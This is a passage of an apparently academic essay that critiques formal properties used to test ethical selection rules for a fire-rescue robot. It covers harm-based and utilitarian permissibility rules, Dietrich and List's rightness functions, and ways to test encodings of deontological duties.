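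The same example works for Harm Avoidance. For Remove Harm, both harms must be present at the start, and each plan must remove one of them.

Limarga and colleagues say the failure occurs because these rules permit every plan that reduces harm, while the theory of choice selects only the best options. I think it occurs instead because the rules sometimes permit nothing. Suppose that a harm-based rule permits at least one plan from Π, and that we remove only forbidden plans. The permitted plan remains, so by Arrow's condition no verdict changes. Aizerman can therefore fail only if the rule permitted nothing from Π. Utilitarianism has the same weakness when there are infinitely many candidate plans. With unlimited comforting, it permits nothing from the full set but something from every nonempty finite subset, so its tick for Aizerman is correct only for sets with a highest score.

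The failure can mislead a program that divides a long list of plans into batches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* includes a relevant condition that is not among the fifteen, called Path Independence:

P(P(X) ∪ P(Y)) = P(X ∪ Y)

Choosing from each batch and then from the winners should give the same result as choosing from all the plans at once. Suppose injury and damage are harmful, one batch contains [evac] and [extg], and another contains only [call]. No New Harm permits neither plan in the first batch. It permits [call] in the second, because no plan in that batch avoids either harm. The final round then contains only [call], so the program approves the worst of the three plans. If the rule compared all three together, it would permit none of them.

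A modeller can also test the program that implements a rule. Fifteen plans form 32,768 different sets and 14,348,907 pairs in which one set contains the other, so a computer can check Arrow's condition for every pair. The test covers only one domain, but it can catch programming errors that a proof about the formula would miss.

### A new harm with an old part

The table's tick for No New Harm under Positive Responsibility is not correct for every list of harms. Suppose there is no fire and the robot has to test its carbon dioxide system while people are inside the building. Only the combination of people and gas is a harm, so the harmful sentence is Inside ∧ Gas. At the start, Inside is true and Gas is false.

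The candidate plans are [release] and [evac, release]. Both make only Gas true, but only [release] leaves people in the gas. Since [evac, release] avoids this harm, No New Harm forbids [release] and permits [evac, release]. Positive Responsibility requires the same verdict for both plans because their new facts are the same, so No New Harm does not satisfy it.

The claim is true if every harmful sentence is a single fact. A fact that was false at the start is true at the end exactly when it is among the new facts. Two plans with the same new facts therefore have the same new harms and get the same verdict.

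Remove Harm and Negative Responsibility together have a similar problem with "or". Suppose that only Ann is in the smoke at the start and that the harmful sentence is "Ann or Bob is in the smoke". One plan gets Ann out and leaves nobody in the smoke. Another gets her out but ends with Bob in it. The same old facts remain after both plans, because Ann is no longer in the smoke and Bob's being there is new. Yet Remove Harm permits only the first plan.

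Limarga and colleagues let any sentence be harmful, and their theorem states no restriction to single facts. If their proofs, which are in a separate online document, assume this restriction, the theorem should state it, because it excludes useful encodings. Grading harm by the number of people hurt, for example, requires sentences such as "at least two people are hurt". Suppose Ann is hurt at the start and two plans both injure Bob, but only one of them treats Ann. The plans produce the same new facts but leave different numbers of people injured.

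A modeller can restore the property by adding a fluent, Gassed, that is true whenever people are inside with the gas, and listing it as the harm in place of the combination. The two plans then have different new facts, but the rule's verdicts do not change. Whether the property holds in this case therefore depends on the modeller's choice of fluents, not on the principle. The rule, rather than the property, gives the sensible answer here, because releasing gas into an empty building is harmless and releasing it onto people is not.

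### What passing the tests proves

A representation theorem would show that only one rule has a given set of properties. Limarga and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such theorem. Without one, a formula can pass the tests and still be badly wrong.

A rule that permits nothing trivially satisfies most of the properties, because they begin "if the rule permits a plan". It passes fourteen of the fifteen tests, failing only Consistency Preservation. A rule that permits everything passes thirteen, failing Maximal Welfare and Beneficence. The five serious rules pass between seven and ten.

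Trivial rules also satisfy the properties that are meant to distinguish a principle. For Utilitarianism, these properties are Consequential Equivalence, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism, and the rule that permits nothing has all three. For No New Harm, they are Positive Responsibility and Harmlessness, and the rule that permits everything has both.

Utilitarianism does have a simple representation theorem if we add Consistency Preservation and consider only finite sets of candidates. By Consistency Preservation, the rule permits some plan. By Maximal Welfare, no candidate scores higher than that plan. By Aggregationism, the rule also permits every other plan with the same score, and by Maximal Welfare it permits none with a lower one. The rule therefore permits exactly the plans with the highest score, which is the definition of Utilitarianism.

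This proof is short because the properties almost restate the rule. Beneficence repeats Hedonism's condition, so testing Hedonism against it can't reveal that the robot gets no credit for preventing injuries when the baseline is the initial state, as it is in both. Testing against properties such as Aizerman, which don't mention goodness or harm, is more likely to reveal something the modeller hadn't noticed.

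None of the fifteen properties tests the goodness function or the list of harms. Suppose a modeller mistakenly gives injury a value of +10 instead of −10. The plan [extg] now scores 10, the highest of any plan, and the robot leaves people in the smoke. Utilitarianism still satisfies the same ten properties. To catch the error, we would need a property about what counts as good or harmful. For example, if two plans end in states that differ only in that someone is injured in one of them, the rule should never permit the plan with the injury while forbidding the other.

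Impartiality also needs its own test. Limarga and colleagues leave it out because they hold that Consequential Equivalence implies it. That is wrong if impartiality means giving everybody's welfare equal weight, because a goodness function that counts Ann's welfare ten times as much as Bob's still gives plans with the same final state the same score. A better test is to swap Ann and Bob throughout the description, including the plans, and check that each plan's verdict stays the same.

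### Relations and reasons

Philosophers have a more general way of representing moral principles, and it does include representation theorems. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) represents a moral theory's verdicts with a "rightness function", which assigns to each choice situation the set of permissible options. A rightness function is a selection rule, and it too may return the empty set.

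Adapting a result by Marcel Richter, they show when such a function can be represented by a relation ≽ between options, so that an option is permissible if it bears this relation to every available option, itself included. For plans, the condition is that if, for each candidate π′, the rule permits π from some set containing both π and π′, then it must also permit π when all these candidates are available together.

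With the initial situation fixed, all five selection rules meet this condition. For Utilitarianism, π ≽ π′ means that π scores at least as high as π′. For Hedonism, it means that π scores higher than the initial state, whatever π′ is. For the harm-based rules, let H(π) be the set of harms that the rule tests and that are present when π ends. Then:

π ≽ π′ ↔ H(π) ⊆ H(π′)

A harm-based rule permits a plan exactly when each of its harms also occurs in every other candidate plan. If one plan ends in injury and another in damage, neither set of harms contains the other, and the rule permits neither plan.

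Dietrich and List also consider a weaker criterion, which permits an option unless some available option is strictly better. This makes no difference for numerical scores, but it changes the harm-based rules considerably. With injury and damage as harms, No New Harm would permit the ten plans that begin with evac or extg and forbid the five that begin with call. When Ann and Bob are trapped in separate rooms, the rule would permit the robot to save either of them and forbid it to wait, and the harms would not need to be reworded.

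On finite sets, this version always permits something. It also satisfies Aizerman, because every forbidden plan has a permitted one that is strictly better, and removing other forbidden plans leaves that better plan in place. However, it violates Arrow's condition. Suppose that Harm Avoidance uses the weaker criterion with injury, damage and fire as harms, and that the candidates are [evac, extg], [evac] and [extg]. It forbids [evac], since [evac, extg] leads only to damage, while [evac] also leaves the fire burning. If we remove [evac, extg], the rule permits [evac], which Arrow's condition rules out because [extg] was already permitted and is still available. The properties are most useful for comparisons like this one, where a modeller must choose between two versions of a rule and can see which properties each one lacks.

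An encoding that fails a property is not necessarily faulty. Dietrich and List repeat Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the large piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium one is now the largest. This rule is sensible, but it violates Chernoff and Arrow. It also violates Iteration, because applying it a second time removes another piece. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that being polite to take is not an intrinsic property of a biscuit.

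Dietrich and List examine the reasons behind a theory's verdicts, meaning which properties of an option matter and which outweigh others. Two theories can agree on every verdict and disagree about the reasons, so no test of verdicts can tell them apart. Dietrich and List prove that a wide class of rightness functions can be represented by such reasons. But if we allow artificial properties such as "being this option in this choice", every function can be represented this way, and the representation explains nothing. The modeller therefore has to decide in advance which properties may count as reasons.

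### Tests for duties

Limarga and colleagues leave deontological principles to future work, but their properties are poorly suited to testing such principles. A rule that permits a plan exactly when it contains no forbidden action judges each plan by itself, as Hedonism does. It therefore satisfies Independence and all the choice properties except Consistency Preservation, whatever action it forbids, so a ban on evacuating people would pass the same tests as a ban on gassing them.

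A prohibition should fail Consequential Equivalence, because reversing a forbidden act, such as shutting a door on somebody, can restore the state but does not undo the violation. The corresponding requirement for duties is that plans with the same violations get the same verdict.

A good test for an absolute prohibition is to offer only one candidate plan. Utilitarianism and the harm-based rules permit any plan that has no alternative. Dietrich and List note that a theory may hold murder impermissible even when it is the only option, which means that the option must not bear the relation ≽ to itself. An encoding of such a theory should reject murder even when it is the only candidate.

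Another test looks at the opening parts of a plan. If a plan breaks no prohibition, then neither does any opening part of it:

Clean(do(a, s)) → Clean(s)

A duty to achieve something should fail the corresponding test. For example, the plan [unlock, lock] fulfils the duty to lock the door again, but its opening part, [unlock], leaves it unfulfilled. If such a duty passes, the modeller has probably encoded it as a prohibition.

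Permissibility may also depend on who is acting. In a case by Bernard Williams that Dietrich and List formalize, a captain is about to kill ten people and offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. A theory that forbids killing, but not letting others kill, requires Jim to decline. The captain then kills all ten, which the theory forbids the captain to do. A selection rule for such duties must therefore take the agent as an input, and a test should change the agent and check that the verdict changes accordingly.

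In some theories, permissibility depends on more than the agent and the full history. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) applies "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" to maxims, which combine an act with its purpose, such as making a false promise in order to get travel money. Testing this encoding requires pairs of cases with the same act and different purposes. Under its definitions, doing something for a purpose is obligatory if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. So if doing and omitting it were both impermissible, both would also be obligatory. The definitions alone do not exclude this inconsistency, so a modeller should check whether the rest of the theory does.

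When duties have priorities, the verdict should not depend on how many sentences the modeller uses to express them. *Formal Raising* (2026) gives each duty a priority and compares two actions at the highest priority level where they violate different numbers of duties. It has no exceptions such as "lying is allowed when it protects life", because protecting life has a higher priority than being truthful. If one action involves only a lie and another only a broken promise, and the two duties have the same priority, the actions tie. But if the modeller writes the ban on lying as two equivalent rules, the lie counts as two violations and the broken promise becomes preferable, although the robot's duties have not changed. Comparing the sets of violated duties by inclusion, as the harm-based rules do with harms, passes this test, but it leaves the lie and the broken promise unranked however the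 modeller words the duties.
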